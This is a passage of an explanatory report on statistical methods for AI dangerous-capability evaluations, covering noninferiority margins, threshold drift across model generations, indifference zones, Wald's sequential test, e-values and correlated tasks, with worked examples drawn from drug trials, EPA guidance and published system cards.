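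FDA is stricter about M1 than M2 because M1 comes from data and M2 from judgment. A trial that fails to rule out M1 gives no assurance that the new drug works. A near miss on M2, such as ruling out a 52% loss of the effect instead of 50%, may be acceptable. Practical limits also influence M2, because requiring a drug to keep much more than half of a small effect can make a trial impossibly large. Drug companies complained that the 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version gave no new definition.

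A margin can also go out of date. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, it saves 20 patients in 100 when 80 would otherwise have died, but only 5 in 100 when 20 would have died. A 20-percentage-point margin based on the first situation would let a useless drug pass in the second. Because death rates after heart attacks were falling, later trials of clot-dissolving drugs based the margin on the ratio of death rates instead of the difference.

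### What carries over to AI

The FDA wrote this guidance for trials of effectiveness and makes no recommendations about using such trials to judge a drug's safety. AI evaluators can use its reasoning but not its numbers. For them, the counterpart of M1 is the distance between the reference and the evaluation threshold, because a new model that exceeds the reference by that much has reached the threshold.

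Suppose the threshold is 50% and the reference succeeds in 120 of 400 attempts, or 30%. The observed distance to the threshold is 20 points, but the upper 95% limit for the reference's true rate is 34.5%, so a cautious estimate of the distance is 15.5 points. A developer willing to use up a third of that distance in one generation would set a margin of about 5 points.

This calculation requires a defensible threshold, and evaluators often turn to comparisons because they don't have one. Drug trials also measure deaths directly, whereas an AI test score is only a proxy for harm. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that it was not sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

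Equal rises in a score can also represent different gains in ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup represents about one hour of human work and a 200-fold speedup about eight. If the hours rise with the logarithm of the speedup, going from 4-fold to 54-fold adds more than four and a half hours, but going from 150-fold to 200-fold adds only about half an hour. A fixed margin of 50 on the speedup scale would therefore allow a much larger gain in ability near the bottom of the scale than near the top.

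### Risk models, expert judgment and measurement noise

A risk model estimates how much harm a given ability would lead to, so an evaluator can set the margin by working backwards from the extra harm a policy tolerates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that many current thresholds are only weakly based on evidence and proposes Bayesian networks as a remedy. Such a network links variables, such as how convincing phishing messages are and how well countermeasures work, and shows how the probability of each depends on the others. The paper uses these networks to develop thresholds, but an evaluator could also use one to find a margin, by raising the AI model's ability in the network until the estimated harm reaches the policy's limit.

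Suppose a policy tolerates a 10% rise in expected harm from an attack that depends on one difficult step, and the reference succeeds at that step 50% of the time. If harm rises only in proportion to the success rate, the margin is 5 percentage points. If each extra point also attracts 2% more attackers, the margin falls to 2.4 points. Testing the model cannot show which assumption about attackers is right, but writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it.

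Expert judgment is quicker than a risk model and may be the only option when there is too little data to build one. Experts can say whether a given improvement would get a novice past a step that usually stops novices. But their reasoning is harder to check, and knowing the test results may influence it. Evaluators can reduce both problems by asking several experts separately before testing starts, then publishing the range of their answers with their reasons.

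Basing the margin on measurement noise, for example by treating any difference within two standard errors as negligible, rewards bad tests. With success rates near 50%, two standard errors of the difference is 14 percentage points at 100 attempts per model and 4.5 points at 1,000, so the developer who did less testing gets a margin about three times as wide.

Setting the margin as a multiple of the standard error also removes the reason to test more. With a margin of two standard errors, a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference passes a noninferiority test 64% of the time, however many attempts it makes. A model that is 10 points more dangerous passes about 14% of the time with 100 attempts but almost never with 1,000. The evaluator should choose the margin on other grounds, then use the noise to determine how many attempts the test needs.

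### How small increases add up

Even a well-justified margin can fail over several generations. Suppose the first model succeeds 20% of the time, and the developer compares each new model only with its predecessor, using a 5-point margin. If each model's success rate is just under 5 points higher than the last, and the tests are large enough to show that the increase is below the margin, the success rate can reach almost 50% after six generations without a failed test.

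Small tests slow this drift, because a model close to the margin usually fails them. In a test with 1,713 attempts per model, a model that is 2 points more capable than its predecessor passes only 54% of the time. More precise tests let models closer to the margin pass, so better testing alone doesn't stop the drift. A developer can also get around the margin by releasing models more often. A 12-point improvement would fail as one release but could pass as three releases of 4 points each.

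Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. Each new drug can be slightly worse than the one before, until one is no better than a placebo. With the margin from the reteplase example, two successive losses of 1.05 points would use up the whole 2.1-point benefit. The FDA's advice helps to prevent this by saying that the existing drug used for comparison must have a well-established effect. The most obvious evidence is trials against a placebo, which a drug approved only by comparison with another drug does not have. The danger is greater in AI because developers deliberately make each model more capable, whereas drug companies do not try to make each drug slightly worse.

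Anthropic recognised this danger in its creative biology questions, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds". Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.8%, Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%. With a 10-point margin and no allowance for sampling error, each newer model would have passed against its predecessor (rises of 3.6 and 7.9 points), but Opus 4.6 would have failed against Sonnet 4.5 (a rise of 11.5 points). Anthropic dropped the questions for Mythos Preview because expert red teaming had superseded them. This was a reasonable decision about a weak test, but it ended a series of scores that could have shown further drift.

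Comparing a model with its predecessor also carries over any doubt about the predecessor. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5. In the worst case, an evaluator who was 80% sure of the first judgment and 90% sure of the second would be only 70% sure, from this argument alone, that Opus 5 was below the threshold.

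### A fixed reference and its costs

The remedy is to compare every new model with the same reference. In the example with six generations, the second new model would fail, because it is almost 10 points above the starting model. Anthropic uses a fixed reference for weapons uplift. Its baseline is the tools available in 2023, and it still used that baseline for Mythos Preview in 2026, so all the uplift that models have added since 2023 counts.

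A fixed reference becomes harder to reproduce as it ages, because researchers can't give a new control group the internet as it was in 2023. Results from earlier control groups may not be a good substitute. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials run before other effective drugs became standard. Nobody knows whether they would have the same effect when added to today's treatment. Similarly, novices who have used AI tools for years might do better or worse without them than the novices of 2023 did.

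An old baseline can also become less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. If other companies' models already provide most of the uplift over 2023, holding back one more model may prevent little harm. A developer could move the baseline to whatever is available now, but this would bring back the drift on a larger scale, because each company's release would raise the baseline for the next company.

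A developer can limit both the rise over the previous model, to catch sudden jumps, and the total rise over a fixed reference, to stop small increases from accumulating. With limits of 5 and 10 points, for example, a third generation could add only 2 points if the first two had each added 4.

If the fixed reference is an earlier model, the developer should keep its weights and its original tools. Suppose the model succeeded 30% of the time when the developer cleared it, but succeeds 40% of the time with newer tools. Using 40% as the reference would hide that 10-point increase. When a reference has to be replaced, the developer can test the old and new references side by side and subtract the difference in their success rates from the remaining allowance. This is more accurate than adding up differences from past trials. If six separate trials each measure a difference with a standard error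 of 2 points, the sum of those differences has a standard error of 4.9 points.

### The changed limit in the virology protocol trial

Developers can also loosen a test by moving its limit. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, graders check 18 points at which an error would ruin the procedure, and each such error counts as a critical failure. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit on average critical failures from 4.5 (25%) to 1.8 (10%), so a model now has to be more capable to fall below it.

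The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, which was on the safe side of both limits. Two months later, the Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 would have crossed the old limit but not the new one. The table shows what a rule-out test would have concluded if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, which is assumed here because Anthropic did not publish the figure. The test rules out the ability only if the lower 95% confidence bound for the average is above the limit in use.

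| Model | Participants with the model | Average critical failures | Lower 95% limit for the average | Rule-out at 4.5 | Rule-out at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 3.3 | No | Yes |

Anthropic said the new limit better represents the bottlenecks people face when carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. A simple calculation lends this some support and suggests that the old limit gave a very early warning. If errors at the 18 points were independent and equally likely, a group averaging 4.5 failures would write a protocol with no critical errors only 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸). A group averaging 1.8 failures would do so 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸).

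Whether 0.6% is low enough to ignore depends on how many people might try and whether they could recognise a good protocol. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a skilled participant will avoid many of them at once. The best protocol in the Mythos Preview trial had two critical failures, less than half the average. A limit on the share of protocols without critical errors would relate more directly to the danger than a limit on the average number of errors.

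The change probably had little effect on safeguards. By the time of the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic was using the result as evidence about known biological weapons, and it was already applying strong protections against that risk.

A revision is easier to defend when it rests on new information about the threat and the people making it have not seen the new model's results. FDA does not accept a claim of noninferiority if the company chose the margin after the results were known. But it accepts that M1 may have to shrink after a trial if flaws in the trial could have hidden a difference. For AI, too, a late change that makes a model harder to clear should need less justification than one that makes it easier. Anthropic's change made models easier to clear, and it happened after the Opus 4.5 group came within 1.1 failures of the old limit.

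In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed the old limit, the new one and its reason for the change. It did not publish the analysis behind the change or say whether it made the change before seeing the Opus 4.6 results. The description of the Mythos Preview trial gives only the new limit, so readers need the earlier card to see that the result crossed the old one. A developer that changes a limit should state when it did so and which results it had already seen, and should report results under both limits for at least the next model.

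Advance warning that limits may change is also useful. When Anthropic introduced a staff survey about automated research for Opus 4.5, it said that the limits were "likely to meaningfully change". Such a warning is honest, but it doesn't justify any particular later change.

### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

Some statisticians would avoid arguments about the margin by not fixing one. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend instead reporting the smallest margin that the data support, such as the 7.8 points in the example with 400 attempts per model. At a 5% error rate, the true difference will be smaller than the reported margin in at least 95% of trials.

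They argue that this bound is more useful than a pass or fail because each decision-maker can use it to calculate a worst case. Suppose that each point by which a new model exceeds the reference causes one unit of harm, and that extra safeguards would prevent the harm at a cost of 5 units. A bound of 7.8 points means up to 7.8 units of harm, so the safeguards are worth having. In the larger trial with 5,000 attempts, the bound was 3.6 points, so the safeguards would not be worth having. In at least 95% of trials, the actual harm will be no greater than the calculated worst case, even though the decision depends on the data. A test with a fixed margin is the right tool only if harm depends only on whether the difference is above or below that margin.

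The guarantee does not hold if someone chooses the error rate after seeing the results. In the same example, the bound is 7.8 points at a 5% error rate, 6.5 at 10% and just under 5.0 at 20%. A developer who wanted to claim a 5-point margin could report the 20% bound. If the true difference were exactly 5 points, a developer who always chose an error rate that gave a bound below 5 would be wrong every time, whatever rate it reported.

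Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. To rule out a difference of a given size at the 5% level, the e-value against it must reach 20 (1/0.05). A simple e-value for this example compares how well the data fit that difference with how well they fit no difference.

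| Error rate | Ordinary bound | Bound from the simple e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 points | 10.9 points |
| 10% | 6.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points | 8.6 points |

The bounds in the last column are wider, but a developer may look at all of them before choosing one. To claim a 5-point margin, it would have to report an error rate of about 82%. The guarantee is now that the actual chance of error, divided by the reported error rate, averages at most 1, whatever rule the developer uses to choose the rate. E-values from independent trials can also be multiplied. If an outside tester repeated the trial and got the same result, the 5% bound would fall from 10.9 points to 8.4.

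Critics object that a test with a data-dependent margin is not a proper test. Ng pointed out in 2003 that an identical repeat of the study would support the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a method should be judged by how well it supports decisions, not by whether it resembles a test.

That reply is convincing for a regulator who knows how harm rises with the score, but few AI evaluators do. They cannot decide from a bound of 7.8 points whether to add safeguards, so they still need a margin fixed in advance. Developers can base the verdict on the fixed margin and publish the bound next to it, measured against both the fixed reference and the previous model.

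## Indifference zones and tests that stop early

More attempts make a test better at recognising models below a limit, but however many the tester makes, some models below the limit will be so close to it that the test rarely clears them. Suppose the limit on a dangerous task is a 20% success rate, and the test may clear a model at exactly 20% at most 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 19.999% produces almost the same scores as one at 20%, so the test clears it only slightly more than 5% of the time.

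### The indifference zone

A designer can solve this problem by setting an indifference zone, a range of true rates near the threshold in which either verdict is acceptable. The test then has to be reliable only at the ends of the zone and beyond. With a zone from 10% to 20%, for example, the designer might require the test to clear a model with a true rate of 20% no more than 5% of the time and a model at 10% at least 95% of the time, but accept either verdict for a model at 15%.

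The number of attempts then follows from the two ends of the zone. If *p*₀ is the lower end and *p*₁ the upper end, the usual approximation for 5% errors is

*n* ≈ [1.645 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

For a zone from 10% to 20%, this gives about 133 attempts. The exact binomial test needs 135 and clears a model with 19 or fewer successes. A zone from 15% to 20% raises the number to about 620. A zone from 19% to 20% needs about 17,000 attempts, and one from 19.9% to 20% needs about 1.7 million.

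The operating characteristic curve plots the chance that the test clears a model against the model's true success rate. For the test with 135 attempts, this chance is almost 100% for models that hardly ever succeed, and still 95% when the true rate is 10%. It then drops steeply, to 81% at a true rate of 12%, 50% at 14.5% and 18% at 17.5%. At the 20% limit it is 5%, and beyond that it flattens out towards zero. The curve for a perfect test would stay at 100% until just before the limit and then fall straight to zero. Extra attempts make the actual curve steeper, but no number of attempts can make it vertical.

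### Why the zone must lie below the limit

US environmental planners call the zone a gray region. In its guidance on planning data collection, EPA (2006) describes it as the range where the answer is "too close to call" and a wrong decision has relatively minor consequences. Whether it lies above or below the limit depends on what the planners presume. In EPA's example, the limit for a contaminant is 100 parts per million. Planners who presume a site is clean put the gray region between 100 and 120, so they tolerate a high chance of missing contamination at 110. Planners who presume the site is contaminated put it between 80 and 100, so they tolerate a high chance of treating a clean site in that range as contaminated.

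A safety test needs the upper end of its indifference zone to be exactly at the limit. Every model at or above the limit is then outside the zone, so the test clears it at most 5% of the time. Centring the zone on the limit removes this protection. With a limit of 20%, a test designed for a zone from 15% to 25% takes about 169 attempts and clears a model at exactly 20% more than 40% of the time.

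Surveys of former radioactive sites follow the same rule. EPA's *Why do I need an LBGR?* explains that the upper end of the gray region equals the release limit, while the lower end, called the lower bound of the gray region (LBGR), varies from site to site. Surveyors divide the width of the region by the standard deviation of their measurements and use the result to calculate how many measurements they need. The lower end should be easy to distinguish from the limit, according to EPA's *What is the LBGR?*, and wrong decisions are more likely for sites whose contamination falls between the two.

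An AI developer choosing the lower end of the zone should consider the new model's likely true rate. If earlier results suggest a rate of about 12%, a test with a zone from 10% to 20% will fail to clear the model about one time in five. The developer can accept that risk or use a narrower zone, which takes more trials, but it shouldn't move the upper end.

The error rates at the two ends can also differ. EPA recommends starting from 1% at both ends and relaxing either figure only with a written reason. For the zone from 10% to 20%, that takes about 265 attempts, twice as many as error rates of 5% would take. EPA reports that its guidance for screening contaminated soil starts from 5% for wrongly rejecting the presumption and 20% for wrongly keeping it. With a presumption of danger and those error rates, the test would need only about 83 attempts, but it would fail to clear one in five models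 whose true rate is 10%.

EPA's planners set error limits at more than two points. In the example where they presume contamination, they allow a 10% chance of releasing a site whose contamination is at the limit of 100, but only a 1% chance if it is at 140. A developer, for instance, can require that a test have less than a 1% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 25%. The 135-attempt test meets this requirement, since its chance of clearing such a model is about 0.15%.

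### From factory inspection to choosing a model snapshot

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from each batch and decides whether to accept the whole batch. The inspection plan should accept nearly all good batches and reject nearly all bad ones, but it can't reliably judge every batch in between. According to Armitage's *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig described a two-stage plan in 1929. The inspector takes a second sample only if the first gives an unclear result, so clearly good and clearly bad batches need less testing. Bartky extended the idea to many stages in 1943.

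At about the same time, Abraham Wald was developing a method for testing military equipment that lets the inspector stop after any item. He published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), a paper for a wider audience, Wald had the investigator choose two values of the quantity under test and an acceptable risk of error at each. Those two values are the ends of an indifference zone.

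Robert Bechhofer applied the same idea in 1954 to choosing the best of several candidates. An AI developer has this problem when it wants to run an expensive safety test on only the most capable of several snapshots. Bechhofer's procedure guarantees a high chance of choosing the best candidate whenever it leads the second best by at least a stated amount. The guarantee requires a minimum lead because no finite test can reliably identify the best candidate when the top two are almost equal.

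Suppose the developer has four snapshots with success rates near 50% and wants a 95% chance of finding the best one if it leads by 10 percentage points. Bechhofer's method requires about 213 attempts per snapshot, or about 851 if the lead is 5 points. If the developer plans for a 10-point lead and the actual lead is smaller, they may choose a weaker snapshot, so the later safety test should allow for another snapshot being up to 10 points more capable. The developer should also test the chosen snapshot with new attempts, because the score that won the comparison is probably too high. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces later versions that collect results step by step to Paulson (1964) and Kim and Nelson (2001).

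### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when the total is far enough above or below zero. With a zone from 10% to 20%, the tester scores each attempt by the logarithm of how many times as likely its result would be at a true rate of 20% as at 10%. A success is twice as likely at 20%, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. A failure is slightly less likely at 20%, so it adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and it takes about six failures to cancel one success.

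For error rates of 5%, the tester clears the model if the total falls to −2.94 and stops without clearing it if the total reaches +2.94. These boundaries are the logarithms of 0.05/0.95 and 0.95/0.05, so testing ends when the results are 19 times as likely at one end of the zone as at the other. The tester would clear a model that fails its first 25 attempts, and would stop without clearing one that succeeds in its first five. Five successes and 45 failures give a total of −1.83, so testing would continue.

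The table compares this test with the fixed test of 135 attempts.

| True success rate | Fixed test clears the model | Wald's test clears the model | Average attempts in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | over 99% | 38 |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 72 |
| 12% | 81% | 83% | 94 |
| 14.5% | 50% | 50% | 106 |
| 17.5% | 18% | 16% | 83 |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 60 |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 23 |

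The two tests have almost the same operating characteristic curve, but Wald's needs about half as many attempts on average at either end of the zone. The figures for Wald's test come from his approximate formulas, and the real averages are slightly higher because the last attempt usually takes the total a little past the boundary. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates takes fewer attempts on average at either end of the zone. Armitage adds that even the highest average, which occurs for models inside the zone, is often below the size of the fixed test. Here the highest average is 106 attempts, while the fixed test takes 135.

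Some tests can run much longer than the average. For a model at 14.5%, the total tends neither up nor down, so testing ends only when chance moves it to a boundary. More than a quarter of these tests last longer than 135 attempts, and roughly one in 20 lasts longer than 300. Wald suggested stopping at some large number of attempts and choosing the more appropriate verdict. Armitage warns that this changes the error rates unless the number is very high. Later statisticians designed tests with a built-in maximum, which need slightly more attempts than Wald's at the ends of the zone but fewer in the middle.

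### What a verdict from inside the zone means

Wald's test is certain to end, so it returns a result even for models it can't reliably classify. A model at 14.5% is below the limit, but the test clears it only half the time. If testers read a failure to clear as "above the limit", they would raise false alarms for half of such models.

Suppose half the models a tester receives have a true rate of 14.5% and half have a true rate of 25%. The test stops at +2.94 for about half of the first group and nearly all of the second, so about a third of the models that reach that boundary are below the 20% limit. Reaching the boundary is good evidence that a model's true rate is above 10%, but poor evidence that it is above 20%.

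To show that a model is above the limit, a tester needs a rule-in test, with an indifference zone that starts at the limit and extends upwards. Sobel and Wald suggested in 1949 running two sequential tests on the same data to choose among three conclusions. For the 20% limit, one test could compare 10% with 20% and the other 20% with 30%. The tester declares the model below the limit if the first test favours 10%, and above it if the second favours 30%. If both favour 20%, the model is too close to the limit for a verdict.

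Some applications need a verdict in only one direction. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learning system that must identify which of its possible actions cause damage too often. The system applies to each action a version of Wald's test with only one boundary, which can declare the action unsafe but never safe. The indifference zone lies below the damage limit, so the test is sure to catch every action above the limit after a finite number of tries. The system may wrongly discard some actions inside the zone, and the actions it keeps haven't been shown to be safe. A developer monitoring a released model could use a test like this to raise an alarm, but not to declare the model safe.

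Evidence also accumulates slowly in Wald's test when the two rates being compared are low and close together. In Kaur's 520-prompt example, with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, each harmless response subtracts only 0.0005 from the total. Even if all 520 responses are harmless, the total reaches only −0.26, less than a tenth of the way to the −2.94 needed to accept the model. The test would need about 17,000 prompts on average to reach a decision on a model with the acceptable rate of 0.05%.

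### The cost of looking repeatedly

Wald's boundaries account for the tester checking the total after every attempt. An ordinary p-value or confidence interval is valid for only one look, after a number of attempts fixed in advance. If a tester recalculates an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%. For a model exactly at the limit, about half of those misses put the whole interval below the limit. A tester who clears the model whenever that happens will wrongly clear it almost 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single look.

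The chance of a false rejection keeps growing as the tester checks the results more often. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks the p-value after every attempt and never gives up is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. A developer who tested for long enough could therefore clear any model that is exactly at the limit.

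A regulator who has promised a maximum false clearance rate needs a method that stays within it however often the tester looks at the results. Stopping when a Bayesian probability reaches a set level doesn't by itself guarantee this. A tester who spreads the prior smoothly over all rates, and stops as soon as the probability that the model is below the limit reaches 95%, would eventually clear even a model exactly at the limit. Some statisticians think the number of looks shouldn't matter, because on the Bayesian view the data and the prior determine that probability and the tester's reason for stopping doesn't change it.

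If the tester knows the number of looks in advance, using a stricter standard at each look can control the total error. In a design that Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials, ten equally spaced looks each use an interval of about 98.9% instead of 95%, which keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value at 5%. The tester has to keep to the schedule and can't add an eleventh look if the tenth is disappointing.

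### E-values and confidence sequences

E-values, which average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, remove the need for a schedule. A tester can update an e-value after every attempt, producing a series called an e-process. The series works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the model's true rate is 20% or more, at odds that give no profit on average if the claim is true.

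One such bet uses the same likelihoods as Wald's test. Each failure multiplies the capital by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each success halves it. At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At higher rates, the gambler loses on average. If the claim is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check the capital after every attempt and clear the model as soon as the capital reaches 20.

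If a model never succeeds, the capital reaches 20 units after 26 attempts, while a fixed test of the same limit needs only 14 attempts without a success. Betting that the model's true success rate is zero would also take only 14 attempts, because each failure would multiply the capital by 1.25 and bring it above 20 units after 14 failures. But a single success would reduce the capital to zero permanently, so this bet suits only models that almost never succeed.

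A confidence sequence extends the method to every possible true rate. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, and with 95% probability every interval in the series contains the true rate. To build the sequence, the tester runs a separate bet against each candidate rate and excludes a rate once the capital from that bet reaches 20. Hait traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

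In one simple version, the gambler spreads the starting capital evenly over all possible true rates. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the e-value against a candidate rate *p* is

1 / [(*n* + 1) × P(exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts at rate *p*)].

The tester excludes a candidate rate when (*n* + 1) times the probability of the observed count under that rate is 5% or less. The factor *n* + 1 appears because every count from 0 to *n* is equally likely when averaged over all possible rates.

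Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of its first 100 attempts. At a true rate of 20%, the probability of exactly 10 successes is 0.336%. Multiplying by 101 gives 34%, so the interval still includes 20%. A test with its length fixed at 100 attempts would have cleared the model, with a p-value of 0.6%. If the model reaches 16 successes in 160 attempts, the probability is 0.0295%. Multiplying by 161 gives 4.8%, so the whole interval is now below 20% and the tester can stop.

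### Stopping when the whole interval is on one side

A confidence sequence gives a simple stopping rule. The tester continues while the interval contains the limit, clears the model if the whole interval is below the limit, and declares the model above the limit if the whole interval is above it. The chance of ever giving a wrong verdict is at most 5%, however close the model is to the limit. Hait uses the same kind of rule to compare two systems, stopping when the interval for the difference between them excludes zero.

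Unlike Wald's test, this rule can leave a model unclassified when the evidence doesn't show which side of the limit it is on. It also doesn't require an indifference zone to be chosen in advance, but models close to the limit still need a very large number of attempts. The table shows how many attempts the sequence in the example would need to show that a model is below the 20% limit, if the model's observed success rate always matched its true rate.

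| True success rate | Attempts before the interval excludes 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 160 |
| 15% | about 770 |
| 19% | about 25,500 |
| 19.9% | about 3.4 million |
| 20% | never |

A model at exactly 20% has at least a 95% chance of never receiving a verdict, because any verdict would be wrong. Testing therefore needs a cap on the number of attempts. With a cap of 1,000, a model at 15% will probably receive a verdict, but one at 19% almost certainly won't. The cap creates its own indifference zone on both sides of the limit, where the test usually ends without a verdict. Stopping at the cap does not increase the chance of a wrong verdict, as long as the tester reports the test as unfinished and applies the protocol's rule for undecided results.

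Wald's test is faster than the confidence sequence when everyone accepts the indifference zone and the model's true rate is likely to be at one end of it. In the example, Wald's test takes 72 attempts on average at a true rate of 10%, while the confidence sequence takes about 160. The confidence sequence is more useful when people disagree about the limit, because the same intervals work for any limit. The tester doesn't have to repeat the test if a regulator prefers a limit of 25% to one of 20%.

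Both methods require results to arrive quickly. If every participant in an uplift trial works during the same eight weeks, the developer saves nothing by checking the results one by one at the end. Sequential tests suit automated tasks much better, especially expensive ones that the tester can run in small batches. The tester should put the tasks in random order, because otherwise the test could stop after a run of hard tasks at the start and clear a model that would have succeeded on later ones.

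### Savings in AI evaluations and audits

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt Wald's test to show that a dangerous capability is absent. They report that when the model lacks the capability, their test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. This is close to the reduction of almost half in the 10% and 20% example.

Many other methods stop when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when it supports a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. By default, it calculates Bayesian intervals with a 97% probability of containing the true rate. In the main experiment, it stopped once an interval was less than 5 points wide or had almost stopped narrowing. Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, most of them with 2,000 planned trials, and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping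 there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail tasks (59% to 84%) than for tasks with continuous scores, because each pass-or-fail result carries less information.

A precise estimate doesn't always show whether a model is above or below the limit. If the limit is 20%, an interval from 18% to 22% is narrow enough for optstop to stop, but the model could be on either side. An interval from 2% to 12% is too wide for optstop to stop, although it already supports clearing the model. For a safety verdict, a tool that stops based on precision therefore stops too early on some models and too late on others.

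Optstop's intervals are also less reliable than stated. In one of Pilditch's simulations of pass-or-fail tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that the intervals may also be unreliable when success rates are close to zero, as they are for many dangerous tasks. The tool partly compensates by treating the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%, so that testing continues longer and rare successes have more chance to appear. Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. None of the nine evaluations had a rate below 1%, so the reported savings don't account for the extra testing it requires.

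*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to make the intervals valid at every look. It selects the most informative tasks first, predicts the results on the rest, for example with a smaller model, and corrects for the prediction errors. It reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with. However, a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks that matter, and the uncertainty from this sampling remains even after the model has attempted every task in the benchmark. Under the *CELEUS* formula, this uncertainty adds 7.3 points to each side of the interval for a benchmark of 500 tasks if the tester reserves a 1% chance of error for it. A small benchmark can therefore prevent a verdict no matter how efficiently the tester uses it.

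In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model. But on some datasets, picking questions at random narrowed the confidence sequence faster than more elaborate methods did. One reason is that the predictions can be wrong for the new model, which is a particular concern when it can do things that earlier models could not.

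Auditors often look for a system's weak points, choosing each case in response to the last. Zhou and colleagues designed a test for such audits that uses two e-processes. The first measures evidence that the system performs below a target on some sizeable group of cases. The second measures evidence that the auditor's search will not find such a group. The audit ends when either reaches 20, and it is inconclusive if neither does before the cases run out. In simulations with a flawed system, an auditor who knew where the flaw was needed only about 15 to 25 cases to show it.

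They also tried the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category, against a target of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the flaw and passed the system. Each pass correctly meant that the auditor had found no flaw, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that none existed.

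Zhou and colleagues prove that this kind of audit can stop early only if it finds a flaw. To pass a system, the auditor must first use up a search budget set in advance, because a search that changes direction might still find a flaw on its next attempt. The same applies to red teamers who change their approach as they look for a dangerous ability. They can stop once they have proved that the ability is there, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it is absent until they have made the full effort they planned.

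How much a test saves by stopping early depends on how close the model is to the limit. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, finds that telling two similar models apart may take almost the whole benchmark. It adds that testing in stages can take more time even when it uses fewer attempts, and that others need a complete log to reproduce the result. A developer should therefore budget for the maximum number of attempts rather than the average, since the models whose verdicts matter most are often the ones that use every attempt.

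## Correlated tasks and many tests at once

An evaluation of 1,000 attempts can consist of one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks or ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The exact test and Wald's test treat these plans alike because both assume that attempts are independent. But a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

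### What repeated runs are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every task and 1 if each task gives the same result every time. A model that succeeds 85% of the time on half the tasks and 15% of the time on the rest has a ρ of about 0.5.

With *m* runs per task, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent attempts. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. For ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, it is 5.5, so 1,000 attempts at 100 tasks give as much information as about 182 independent attempts (1,000/5.5). The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 attempts among tasks at the same ρ.

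| Tasks × runs per task | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error near a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 500 × 2 | 667 | 1.9 points |
| 100 × 10 | 182 | 3.7 points |
| 20 × 50 | 39 | 8.0 points |
| 5 × 200 | 10 | 15.9 points |

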